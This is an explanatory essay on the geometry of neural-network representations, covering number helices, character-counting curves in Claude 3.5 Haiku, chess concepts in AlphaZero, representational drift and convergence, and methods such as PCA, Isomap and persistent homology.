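To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, one of the three models, a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted an activation for the right number. The real activation raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. An artificial activation computed from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, against 3.09 for a polynomial formula with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. They also identified the layers that build a helix for the sum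 and the layers that read it. They suspect that the model combines two helices into one using identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$, but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix also did less well on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has further structure.

Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that the familiar decimal digits are also a code of this kind, since the last digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two every hundred.

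Llama-3.1-8B uses the same number code to answer questions about the calendar. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to find which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. It does not rotate August around a circle of twelve months.

They showed this by moving parts of activations between prompts. Inserting the sum from "6+8=" into any question about months led the model to answer "February", about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. Inserting the sum from a month question into an addition prompt produced either the expected number or one exactly 100 too high, such as 114, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. At the layer where the model combines its inputs, the researchers found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but no reliable circle of months.

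These results are compatible with the earlier ones because Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the word for the starting day, which supplies an input to the calculation, while Feucht and colleagues examined the end of the prompt, where the model does the sum. The finding by Feucht and colleagues covers one model and questions that involve adding. It means that rotating Wednesday to Sunday around a circle of weekdays is a poor description of what this model does.

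### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a curved representation through nearly the whole calculation that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line will end, a model needs the width, the number of characters so far and the length of the next word. People can see when they are running out of room, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, which doesn't indicate how many characters each token contains.

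In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line is 42 characters long so far, ending with "also called". If the text is about element 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. If it is about element 13, the next word is "aluminum", which is too long, and Haiku predicts a line break.

When the researchers averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions. A linear probe could still predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line. An SAE-like method broke the curve into ten overlapping pieces. One dictionary entry was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, much as place cells respond to overlapping stretches of a corridor.

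A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts clearly apart, while giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A rippled curve is a compromise. As a simplified example, take two points 10° apart on a circle of radius 1. The distance between them is about 0.17. Now add a second circle that turns three times as fast, and shrink both so that every point is still 1 from the origin:

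$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos3\theta,\ \sin3\theta).$$

The same two points are now about 0.39 apart, which makes them easier to distinguish, but some distant points now look misleadingly more alike than closer ones. Cosine similarity, the standard measure of how alike two activations are, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In this example it falls to −0.25 for points 60° apart, then rises to 0.25 for points 120° apart. Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rebound in Haiku and call it "ringing".

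Several attention heads combine to produce the curve. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the first layer, each head's output moves along an almost straight line as the count rises, but different heads are active over different ranges of the count. If one head's output moves along one axis until the count reaches 40 characters, and another's then starts moving along a second axis, their sum changes direction at 40. Five heads produce a rough curve, and heads in the next layer refine it.

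Each of these heads roughly estimates the number of characters since the last line break. For the first few tokens of a line, it attends only to that break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. This pattern indicates roughly how many tokens have passed since the break, and the head converts that number to characters at about four per token. It then adjusts the estimate if the tokens are longer or shorter than average.

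Other heads detect the end of the line. Haiku stores the line width at the line-break token, on a similar curve, and these heads twist one curve to line it up with the other. If the count and the width were angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$ on one circle, rotating the count by a fixed angle $\delta$ would give a similarity of

$$\cos(\theta_k-\theta_i-\delta),$$

which is highest when the width exceeds the count by a set amount. The same head can therefore detect the end of a line of any width. Two numbers on a straight line don't offer this, because their product just keeps growing. In Haiku, the similarity between matching counts and widths was at most about 0.25 before the twist and close to 1 after it, with the count slightly below the width. One such head responds in nearly the same way to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

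Near its output, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from averages, and it scored 0.91 on real text, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

They tested this account by intervening on the model's representations. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count seriously impaired only the prediction of line breaks. Replacing the part that represented 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum". They also used the mechanism to create an illusion. The symbols "@@" mark positions in listings of changes to code, and some of the counting heads attend to them as they would to a line break. When "@@" was inserted into the passage about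 elements, those heads attended to it and Haiku stopped predicting the break, though the line was no shorter. Most of 180 other two-character sequences had only a moderate effect, and most of the few disruptive ones also came from code.

Some steps are still unexplained, including how Haiku derives one width from several earlier lines of different lengths. But the tests cover the representation, the heads that build it and its effect on the output, so they establish much more than a picture of a curve could.

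### Trees, lattices and fractals

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) reports that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, encodes the evolutionary relationships between species as distances along a curved manifold, which is mostly flat with some more sharply curved deviations. Measuring along the manifold makes sense because straight-line distances can't exactly match those in a branching tree. However, related species also share general properties, such as the proportions of the four DNA letters, and an arrangement based on those could resemble a family tree without tracking descent. Training on biological sequences also doesn't reliably produce the tree. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein language models consistently failed to recover evolutionary relationships on its benchmark, though those models process proteins rather than whole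 genomes.

Some representations take their shape from the prompt. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, mention an experiment in which Park and colleagues prompted a language model with a random walk on a lattice, and the model's representations formed a manifold shaped by that prompt. An interpreter couldn't have listed such a shape in advance, because it depends on what the user writes.

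Engels and colleagues describe work by Shai and colleagues, who trained a small transformer on data from a hidden Markov model, a process whose visible outputs depend on a state that an observer can't see. Shai and colleagues predicted and then confirmed that the transformer would use a fractal structure to represent the probability of each next token.

A fractal can arise from ordinary record-keeping about such a state. Imagine a machine with a hidden switch that flashes red or green at random. After a red flash, a switch that is on turns off two times in three. After a green flash, a switch that is off turns on two times in three. If $p$ is an observer's probability that the switch is on, each flash changes it as follows:

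$$\text{red: } p\to\tfrac{p}{3},\qquad \text{green: } p\to\tfrac23+\tfrac{p}{3}.$$

After one flash, $p$ can't be between 1/3 and 2/3. After two, it also can't be between 1/9 and 2/9 or between 7/9 and 8/9. Each further flash removes the middle third of every remaining interval, and the values that are never removed form a fractal called the Cantor set. A network that had to predict something that depended on the switch would benefit from tracking $p$, so its activations might show the same pattern of gaps. Someone who didn't know about the switch could easily think the pattern meaningless, even though each point in it is a probability.

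### Why these shapes appear

Karkada and colleagues trace many of the shapes to regularities in text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January appears near February about as often as June appears near July. The researchers call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount barely changes how often they appear together.

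A small example shows how it produces a circle. Suppose the four seasons have these strengths of association in some body of text:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In a word embedding, multiplying two words' lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results should give the strength of their association. The following lists do this, once we add the same constant, 2.25, to every result:

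- Spring: (1.22, 0, 0.5)
- Summer: (0, 1.22, −0.5)
- Autumn: (−1.22, 0, 0.5)
- Winter: (0, −1.22, −0.5)

The first two numbers put the seasons around a circle in the right order. The third adds a smaller up-and-down ripple. An embedding with only two numbers per season would keep the circle but lose the ripple. Nobody put a circle into the table, and its only information about the calendar is which seasons go together.

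Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this for word embeddings. Sequences that wrap around, like the months, form closed loops, and sequences with two ends, like historical years, form open curves. In both cases, the finer ripples are weaker. The predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. The months still formed a circle after the team removed all the information about which months appear together, because their associations with the many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore the order.

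On this account, a model can acquire a circle of weekdays without needing to rotate it, which would explain why GPT-2 has one but can't do weekday arithmetic. The proof covers only word embeddings, but language models also adjust a word's representation to its context. For example, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when the context shows that "May" is a month.

A second theory concerns how to read distances from such a shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates and the number of days from one to another. They assume that different values have different representations, that the representation changes continuously with the value, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the squared distance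 $d^2$ and falls as it grows. If the similarity is $g(d^2)$, it is approximately $1+g'(0)\,d^2$ for small $d$, where the slope $g'(0)$ is negative. Two activations of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so the distance between their representations is about

$$\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d.$$

Adding up many small steps gives their theorem that lengths along the manifold are proportional to lengths in the concept itself. In the example with two circles, the factor is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, everywhere along the curve. The ripples lengthen the curve and create false resemblances between distant points, but lengths measured along the curve still have the right proportions.

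Modell and colleagues checked this in two models. For dates of the year, distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with distance in the calendar. For colours, the match with the colour wheel was weak. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, the points were in almost perfect order, but their spacing did not match the calendar. The correlation between distances was 0.99 when they instead placed each year by the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. It still shows that a model can keep items in a familiar order without spacing them as people do.

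### Shapes that already had names

In nearly all these cases, researchers could recognise the shape because they already had a name for what it represents. They coloured the points by weekday, number or date and saw that the colours were in order. To apply the theory of distances, researchers must also propose a set of values first, and Modell and colleagues admit that this would be hard for something like emotions. The successes show that unfamiliar encodings often have familiar content. They are much weaker evidence about how often the content is unfamiliar, because a curve that represented something without a name would have been much harder to notice.

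The line-breaking study is a partial exception. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they hadn't thought to separate the line width from the current character count. The dictionary entries that eventually led them to the right quantities were also confusing until tested on specially constructed text. Still, they found a character count, which anyone can understand.

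Goodfire reports two curves that represent less familiar concepts. A search that didn't start from a chosen concept found a curve of words ordered by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Such near-rhymes are called "slant rhymes", but probably few people would have thought to look for a scale of them. In a model of epigenetic data, which concern how cells regulate their genes, the company found a curve that corresponds to a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. Although the class was new, researchers could evidently connect it to a disease they knew.

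The data may already contain other shapes that nobody has interpreted. Modell and colleagues got their clean results by keeping only a few main directions of variation, and the directions they left out often had clear structure too. They think a model could encode distances that are useful to it but match no human understanding of the concept. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of SAE entries from GPT-2 by how hard they were to split into simpler features. The groups for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring groups or whether there were few hard-to-split features to find.

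## Whether representations drift away from human ones

Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-maker who starts with maps that people can read and moves away from them one improvement at a time. Most of the circles, helices and trees that researchers have found in real networks represent things with ordinary names, but each finding describes a network at only one point in time. If representations drift, becoming less like human ones as AI systems improve, our success in reading current models is little evidence that we will be able to read later ones. Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" differently, for a slow change in the set of neurons that respond to a familiar stimulus.

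### Measuring drift

To measure drift, researchers need something human to compare a network with, a score for how well the two match, and a quantity along which the score could fall. If $H$ is the human reference, $h_t$ is the network's representation at point $t$ and $s$ is the score, drift means that

$$s(h_t, H)$$

goes down as $t$ goes up.

The reference might be people's judgements of which things are alike, concepts people defined in advance (such as control of the centre in chess), or brain recordings, which often come from monkeys. The quantity $t$ might be training time, the size of the network or its ability at some task. Some researchers use the layer instead, but a difference between layer 2 and layer 15 arises within a single calculation and needn't be larger in a stronger network.

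The choice of score also affects how much drift is measured. A linear probe's accuracy can fall because the network has lost a concept, or only because it now encodes the same concept along a curve.

### Three items and three distances

A network may give a picture a list of 1,000 numbers, while a person gives only a rating, so we can't compare the two entry by entry. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances instead. As Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, put it, RSA compares tables of dissimilarities rather than the underlying features. Here is an invented example with three pictures:

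| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Lizard and leaf | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Dog and leaf | 9 | 8 | 10 |

People put the lizard with the dog, since both are animals. Network A puts it with the leaf, perhaps because both are green. To get an RSA score, we correlate each network's column with the human one. Network B's distances are in the same order as the human distances, so its rank correlation is 1. Its ordinary correlation is 0.92 because the proportions differ. Network A has a rank correlation of 0.5 and an ordinary correlation of −0.2, so the choice of correlation determines whether it resembles people a little or not at all.

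Three items are far too few for a real study. Three items give three distances, which can be ranked in only six ways, so random distances would match the human ranking one time in six. With 100 items there are 4,950 distances, and a match by chance is much less likely.

Rotating a network's activation space or enlarging it uniformly leaves the representational similarity analysis (RSA) score unchanged, so neither change registers as drift. RSA can still give misleading results when representations lie on rippled curves, because straight-line distances understate how far apart some points are along the curve.

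### Why representations might become alien

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a forecast of drift by Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger wrote the post after a long exchange with Olah, but warned that the interpretation was Hubinger's own. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones use confused abstractions, and models near human ability use crisp abstractions that people recognise. Beyond that point, the abstractions become increasingly alien. If this is right, interpretability will get easier for a while before it gets harder, so good results in the easier period can't rule out the later decline.

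The conjecture is hard to test because the level of human ability varies by task. Chess is a good test case because programs surpassed the best human players long ago.

Another reason to expect drift is that some systems learn from their own experience rather than from data that humans made. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, point out that networks may learn human concepts only because their training data comes from humans. For image classifiers, people even choose the categories.

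A network also has limited capacity, which pushes it to merge distinctions that don't help with its task. People's tasks differ from the network's, so the distinctions worth keeping may differ too.

Written reasoning may slow this drift, because a model that writes out its reasoning has to put its intermediate results into words, while the steps of an unwritten calculation need not correspond to words. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unwritten reasoning measured how much models can do in their activations, but did not measure whether those activations have become less like human concepts.

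### Why representations might converge

The opposite view is that the world itself favours certain concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth sets out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually a small summary of the whole, and people typically use these summaries as their concepts. For example, someone who wants to know the air pressure in a tyre needs the air's temperature and density, not the positions of all its molecules. Wentworth also claims that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

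Human languages are an obvious source of counterexamples. Russian speakers have to choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue, where English has one word for both. But Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who mention this case in *Xeno-Interpretability*, note that having a word for something is different from being able to represent it. English speakers can still see the difference between the two blues. I think the phrase "far away" is the more serious difficulty, because what counts as a good summary depends on what someone wants to predict, and an AI system might need to predict things that people never have.

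In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from pictures and another from text. Their evidence was that larger language models organised captions more similarly to how vision models organised the matching pictures.

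If models converged with one another, that would not show that they had converged with people. Pierucci and colleagues observe that two models trained separately could arrive at the same distinction while people still had no adequate description of it. The models may also agree because they share a source. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to the training data, and people wrote the captions and took most of the photographs. In that case the agreement would be encouraging for people trying to interpret those models, but poor evidence about a system that learned without human data.

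### Who is near whom

Gröger and colleagues also doubted the measurements behind the Platonic hypothesis. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Brbić says they began by asking why two random, untrained networks should get a similarity score above zero.

Larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are no more alike. Some scores rise automatically when a network's activations have more entries relative to the number of test items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives models with more layers more chances of a lucky match. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 possible pairs of layers, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

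To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that each picture went with the wrong caption, and repeated the whole comparison many times. This gave a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated models would rarely exceed. If the original score $s$ is above the threshold, the calibrated score is

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

and otherwise it is zero. Suppose two small models score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and two large models score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both calibrated scores are about 0.17, so the apparent improvement was an effect of size.

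They applied this method to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. One score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Another score, mutual nearest neighbours, counts how many of the ten items closest to each picture in the vision model are also among the ten closest to its caption in the language model. About 1% would overlap by chance. This score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration.

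Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. The models would be like two subway maps that show the same neighbouring stations but place them different distances apart.

Two later papers dispute what converges. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison between CKA and nearest neighbours mixed up two differences, since CKA is both more global and more sensitive to exact distances. They added a global test that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this overlap also rose with ability. The trend flattened when they also required the shared links to match in length, and again when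 they replaced straight-line distance with a measure that allows for curved geometry.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that this seemingly global test is mostly local. The shortest network must include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, we could add it, remove a longer link from the same item and get a shorter network. Such links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models they studied.

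They also found a problem with the calibration. For the LLaMA-1 language models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from each model's own features, without measuring how well the models matched, because the threshold for the best pair of layers rises with the effective number of dimensions. When they fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh's team had, the calibrated trend with size kept its original direction. So the agreement about neighbours looks solid, but whether models also converge on a larger layout is still open.

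### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself without seeing any human games. It plays far better than any person when its network is combined with a search through possible moves. If superhuman ability or a lack of human data pushed out human concepts, those concepts should be hard to find in AlphaZero.

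McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the network throughout its training, which lasted a million steps. They took positions from human games and scored each one for a long list of concepts. Some were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops, and others came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that draws on human chess knowledge. For each concept, they trained separate linear probes on different layers of the network at different stages of training.

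Many human concepts became easier to find in AlphaZero's network as it improved. The probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position in the first 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, they reached an $R^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers onwards, and accuracy levelled off at about 128,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, especially those about pawns, never became easy to predict, but this may be because the probes could use only a few of the 16,384 numbers in each layer.

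McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction from AlphaZero's network was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for this because its search continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network has to look ahead a little. The mismatch came from how the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation, but someone who saw only the mismatch might have put it down to an alien idea of what makes a position good.

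Some results also suggested divergence. In well-trained networks, probes for threats and for the difference in pieces did best in an early layer and much worse in later layers. Probes for Stockfish's measure of material, roughly the value of the pieces on the board, became less accurate in the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The network may have used these quantities and then discarded them, or re-encoded them in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

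The human concepts that probes find in AlphaZero are good evidence against the idea that such concepts disappear once a system passes human ability. But probes find only concepts that people have labelled, and AlphaZero may also have concepts that humans lack. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and tried teaching some of its concepts to grandmasters.

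### Later layers of a chess transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, go further and describe a drift towards alien representations in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes to recognise six strategic concepts, such as a knight outpost (a square where a knight is hard to drive away). The best probes were about 80% to 85% accurate for well-defined concepts in the early layers, but typically only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues write that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable.

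The experiment compares layers within one network, so it doesn't show that representations drift away from human ones as networks get stronger. The last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has used the fact that a knight has an outpost, it may not need to keep that fact in a readable form. Similarly, a human player's decision to move the knight to e5 doesn't include the reasons for it.

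The probes also seem to have had too few examples to learn from. The most flexible one read the activations for every token in the position, so it had more information than the others, yet it did worst, with 57% to 67% accuracy on ordinary chess against 77% to 86% for the best method. If the sample was too small, a low score in a late layer could partly reflect a concept that is harder to extract from limited data.

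Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The best method's score fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. They take this to mean that the network relies on memorised patterns. The drop at least shows that what the probes found was partly specific to ordinary chess positions.

Depth doesn't have the same effect in every network. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that convolutional networks, an older design for processing images, matched human judgements of shapes best in their final layer, while vision transformers trained on pictures with text did so in their middle layers.

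### Better vision, worse models of the brain

The clearest evidence that representations drift away from human ones as networks become more capable comes from vision. Since the early 2010s, neuroscientists have used image-recognition networks to predict the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region of the primate brain that helps to recognise objects. The researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the network's activations, then test the formula on new pictures. For years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted neurons better.

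Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that improvements in networks' accuracy no longer came with better predictions of neural activity. They tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, predicted the neurons' responses as well as one with 84.9%, and the best predictions at each level of accuracy got worse as accuracy rose. Each monkey saw only 14 images, but the same pattern appeared in three separate public datasets.

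A later review, Linsley, Feng and Serre's *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), reports that the turning point on one benchmark came at about 70% ImageNet accuracy. Networks with that accuracy explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate ones explained less. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

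The review also compares the parts of a picture that people and networks use to recognise an object. Participants in an online game highlighted the parts that helped them, and the researchers correlated these human maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest match captured about half the variation in the human maps, and agreement fell steeply among more accurate networks. Some of these relied on backgrounds, textures or even watermarks.

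This matches the rise and then fall that Olah predicted. However, people can see and name watermarks, even though they don't use them to recognise a fish. At least some of this drift is therefore a change in which ordinary features a network relies on, and an interpreter could describe that change. The review calls some of the new strategies "inscrutable", so this may not explain all of the drift.

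High accuracy does not require this drift. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to recognise objects and also to attend to the parts of each picture that people had highlighted. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best of the ordinary networks, without losing accuracy in recognising objects. The mismatch seems to come mainly from training methods and data.

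### Compression and typical birds

The evidence is more mixed for language models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with results from classic psychological experiments in which people sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories and rated how typical each item was. Most people, for example, think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

The models' groupings broadly matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, they averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. The match with human typicality ratings was weaker. The researchers measured how close each item was to the name of its category in the model's input layer, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with the ratings. For most text-generating models, the correlation was below 0.15.

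Shani and colleagues explain the difference by compression. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities, and a lower total is more efficient. The first is the number of bits needed to say which category an item belongs to, which is 1 bit per item when eight items are split into two equal groups and 2 bits when they are split into four. The second is how widely the members of each category are spread around its centre. The models' groupings always had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are useful for flexible reasoning.

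I don't find this part convincing. They formed the models' groups with k-means, which works by reducing this kind of spread, so those groups had an advantage over categories that people developed for other purposes. They also found no clear relation between the compression score and performance on a general knowledge test, so the results don't show that more capable models compress more.

The results do not show drift with size or training either. BERT-large, a model with 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), matched human categories at 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times larger. Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 stages of training. Its match with human categories rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then kept rising slowly. The layer with the best match moved from the 29th to the 23rd, so someone who measured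 only layer 29 might have mistaken this shift for a decline.

### Training networks back towards human judgements

If drift comes partly from training, researchers can try to reverse it. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) did this for several vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They showed people and models three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. In the hardest cases for the models, the three pictures came from broadly different categories, so the answer depended on a general idea such as being alive. One standard model put lizards close to some plants and fruits because they shared a colour, texture or background, much as network A did in the example above.

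There are too few human judgements to retrain a large model directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore adjusted one model to imitate the judgements they had, used it to label many more picture triplets, and trained the other models on those labels.

| Type of choice | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
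| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the edge of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Guessing would give 33%. The retrained models can score higher than the agreement among people because the majority's choice counts as correct, and individuals often choose differently. Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more human. For choices between broad categories, its correlation with how long people took to decide rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

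Before retraining, the models organised images differently from people and from each other. Afterwards, the models were much more alike. This seems at odds with the idea that capable models converge on one representation of reality on their own, although Muttenthaler's models differed more in training method than in ability.

Retraining mostly improved the models' other skills too. They did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning new categories from a single labelled example of each, and they made fewer mistakes on photographs chosen to fool image classifiers. The more human-like representations were usually more useful in these tests, which is evidence against a simple trade-off between ability and resemblance to people.

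Both this method and the one Linsley and colleagues used depend on human judgements. People can easily say whether a lizard belongs with a dog or a leaf, but their judgements would help less with a system whose most useful distinctions people had never drawn.

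## Recovering the shape of a representation

With some methods, researchers can look for a shape in a cloud of activations without human judgements or labels, then try to work out what the shape represents. Each of these methods suits some shapes and distorts others, which is easiest to see on a known shape, such as twelve points spaced 30° apart on a circle of radius 1.

### Principal components

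Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. Subtract the average activation $\bar h$ from each of the $m$ activations $h_i$. The first component is the direction $v$, of length 1, that makes this variance as large as possible:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2.$$

The second component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Researchers usually plot the first two or three. If the circle of twelve points lies in a plane of a 4,096-dimensional space, PCA finds that plane and shows the circle undistorted. Gurnee and colleagues used PCA to find the six dimensions of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-counting curve. These six dimensions hold 95% of the variance among the average activations.

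PCA works best on flat structures, and it ranks directions by variance, which isn't the same as importance. Suppose a network encodes an angle $\theta$ on two circles, one of which turns three times as fast and is slightly larger:

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ 1.1\cos3\theta,\ 1.1\sin3\theta).$$

The fast circle accounts for 55% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot shows only that circle. Points 120° apart land on the same spot in the plot, although they are 1.73 apart in the full space.

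PCA plots can also make a straight scale look curved. If cold, mild and hot have perpendicular directions, they form an equilateral triangle in the plot, with mild off to one side rather than between cold and hot. With more temperatures and some overlap between neighbours, the triangle becomes an arch. An arch in a PCA plot is therefore poor evidence that a scale wraps around.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that deleting a set of components to test it could also damage other features, which may share the same directions through superposition. They thought the risk was lower for the character count, which is active almost all the time.

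### Distances along a curve

On a bent shape, straight-line distance can be a poor guide to how far apart two values are. Isomap, which Joshua Tenenbaum, Vin de Silva and John Langford introduced in 2000, estimates distances along the shape from the points alone:

1. Link each point to its nearest few neighbours, and record the lengths of the links.
2. For every pair of points, find the shortest route through the links.
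3. Arrange the points in a few dimensions so that their distances match the route lengths as closely as possible.

The last step is called multidimensional scaling (MDS), and it works with any table of distances. On the circle, neighbouring points are 0.518 apart, so the six-link route between opposite points is 3.11 long. The true distance along the circle is 3.14, whereas the straight line through the middle is 2 long.

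This works only if the points are dense enough that short links stay on the shape. If the shape folds back close to itself, one false link between two folds creates a short cut that can change a large share of the routes.

The shape must also be one that can lie flat without stretching. A rolled-up sheet can, but a sphere can't, and neither can a circle if we measure distances around it. In a flat layout, the points a quarter-turn to either side of the top would both have to be at the midpoint between top and bottom, though they are half a circle apart. With many points, Isomap's two-dimensional layout of a circle of radius 1 is a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. This keeps the points in order, but puts neighbours about 41% too far apart and opposite points about 10% too close.

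### Counting loops

Persistent homology discards most of the information about distance and counts separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces. It links every pair of points no further apart than a scale $r$ and fills in each triangle whose three sides are all present. It then increases $r$ gradually, recording when each loop appears and when triangles fill it in. Loops that last over a wide range of scales are more likely to belong to the shape, and brief ones are usually noise. The Betti curves that researchers compared with the activity of rats' place cells record how many such holes are present at each stage.

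For the twelve points, the links form a closed ring at a scale of 0.518. The hole in the middle stays open until 1.73, when links reach a third of the way round and triangles cover it. If a stray point is added at the centre, it is exactly 1 from all the others, so at a scale of 1 it links to every point on the ring and the loop disappears. The count is reliable only if the points lie close to the shape and cover it without large gaps. The more sharply the shape bends, the smaller the gaps must be.

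Activations can form a loop even when the content they represent does not. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The car's position runs from a wall at one end to a goal at the other, but the curve of activations closes up because the model gives the wall and the goal neighbouring activations. Persistent homology would count one loop but would not show that the two ends of the valley are far apart.

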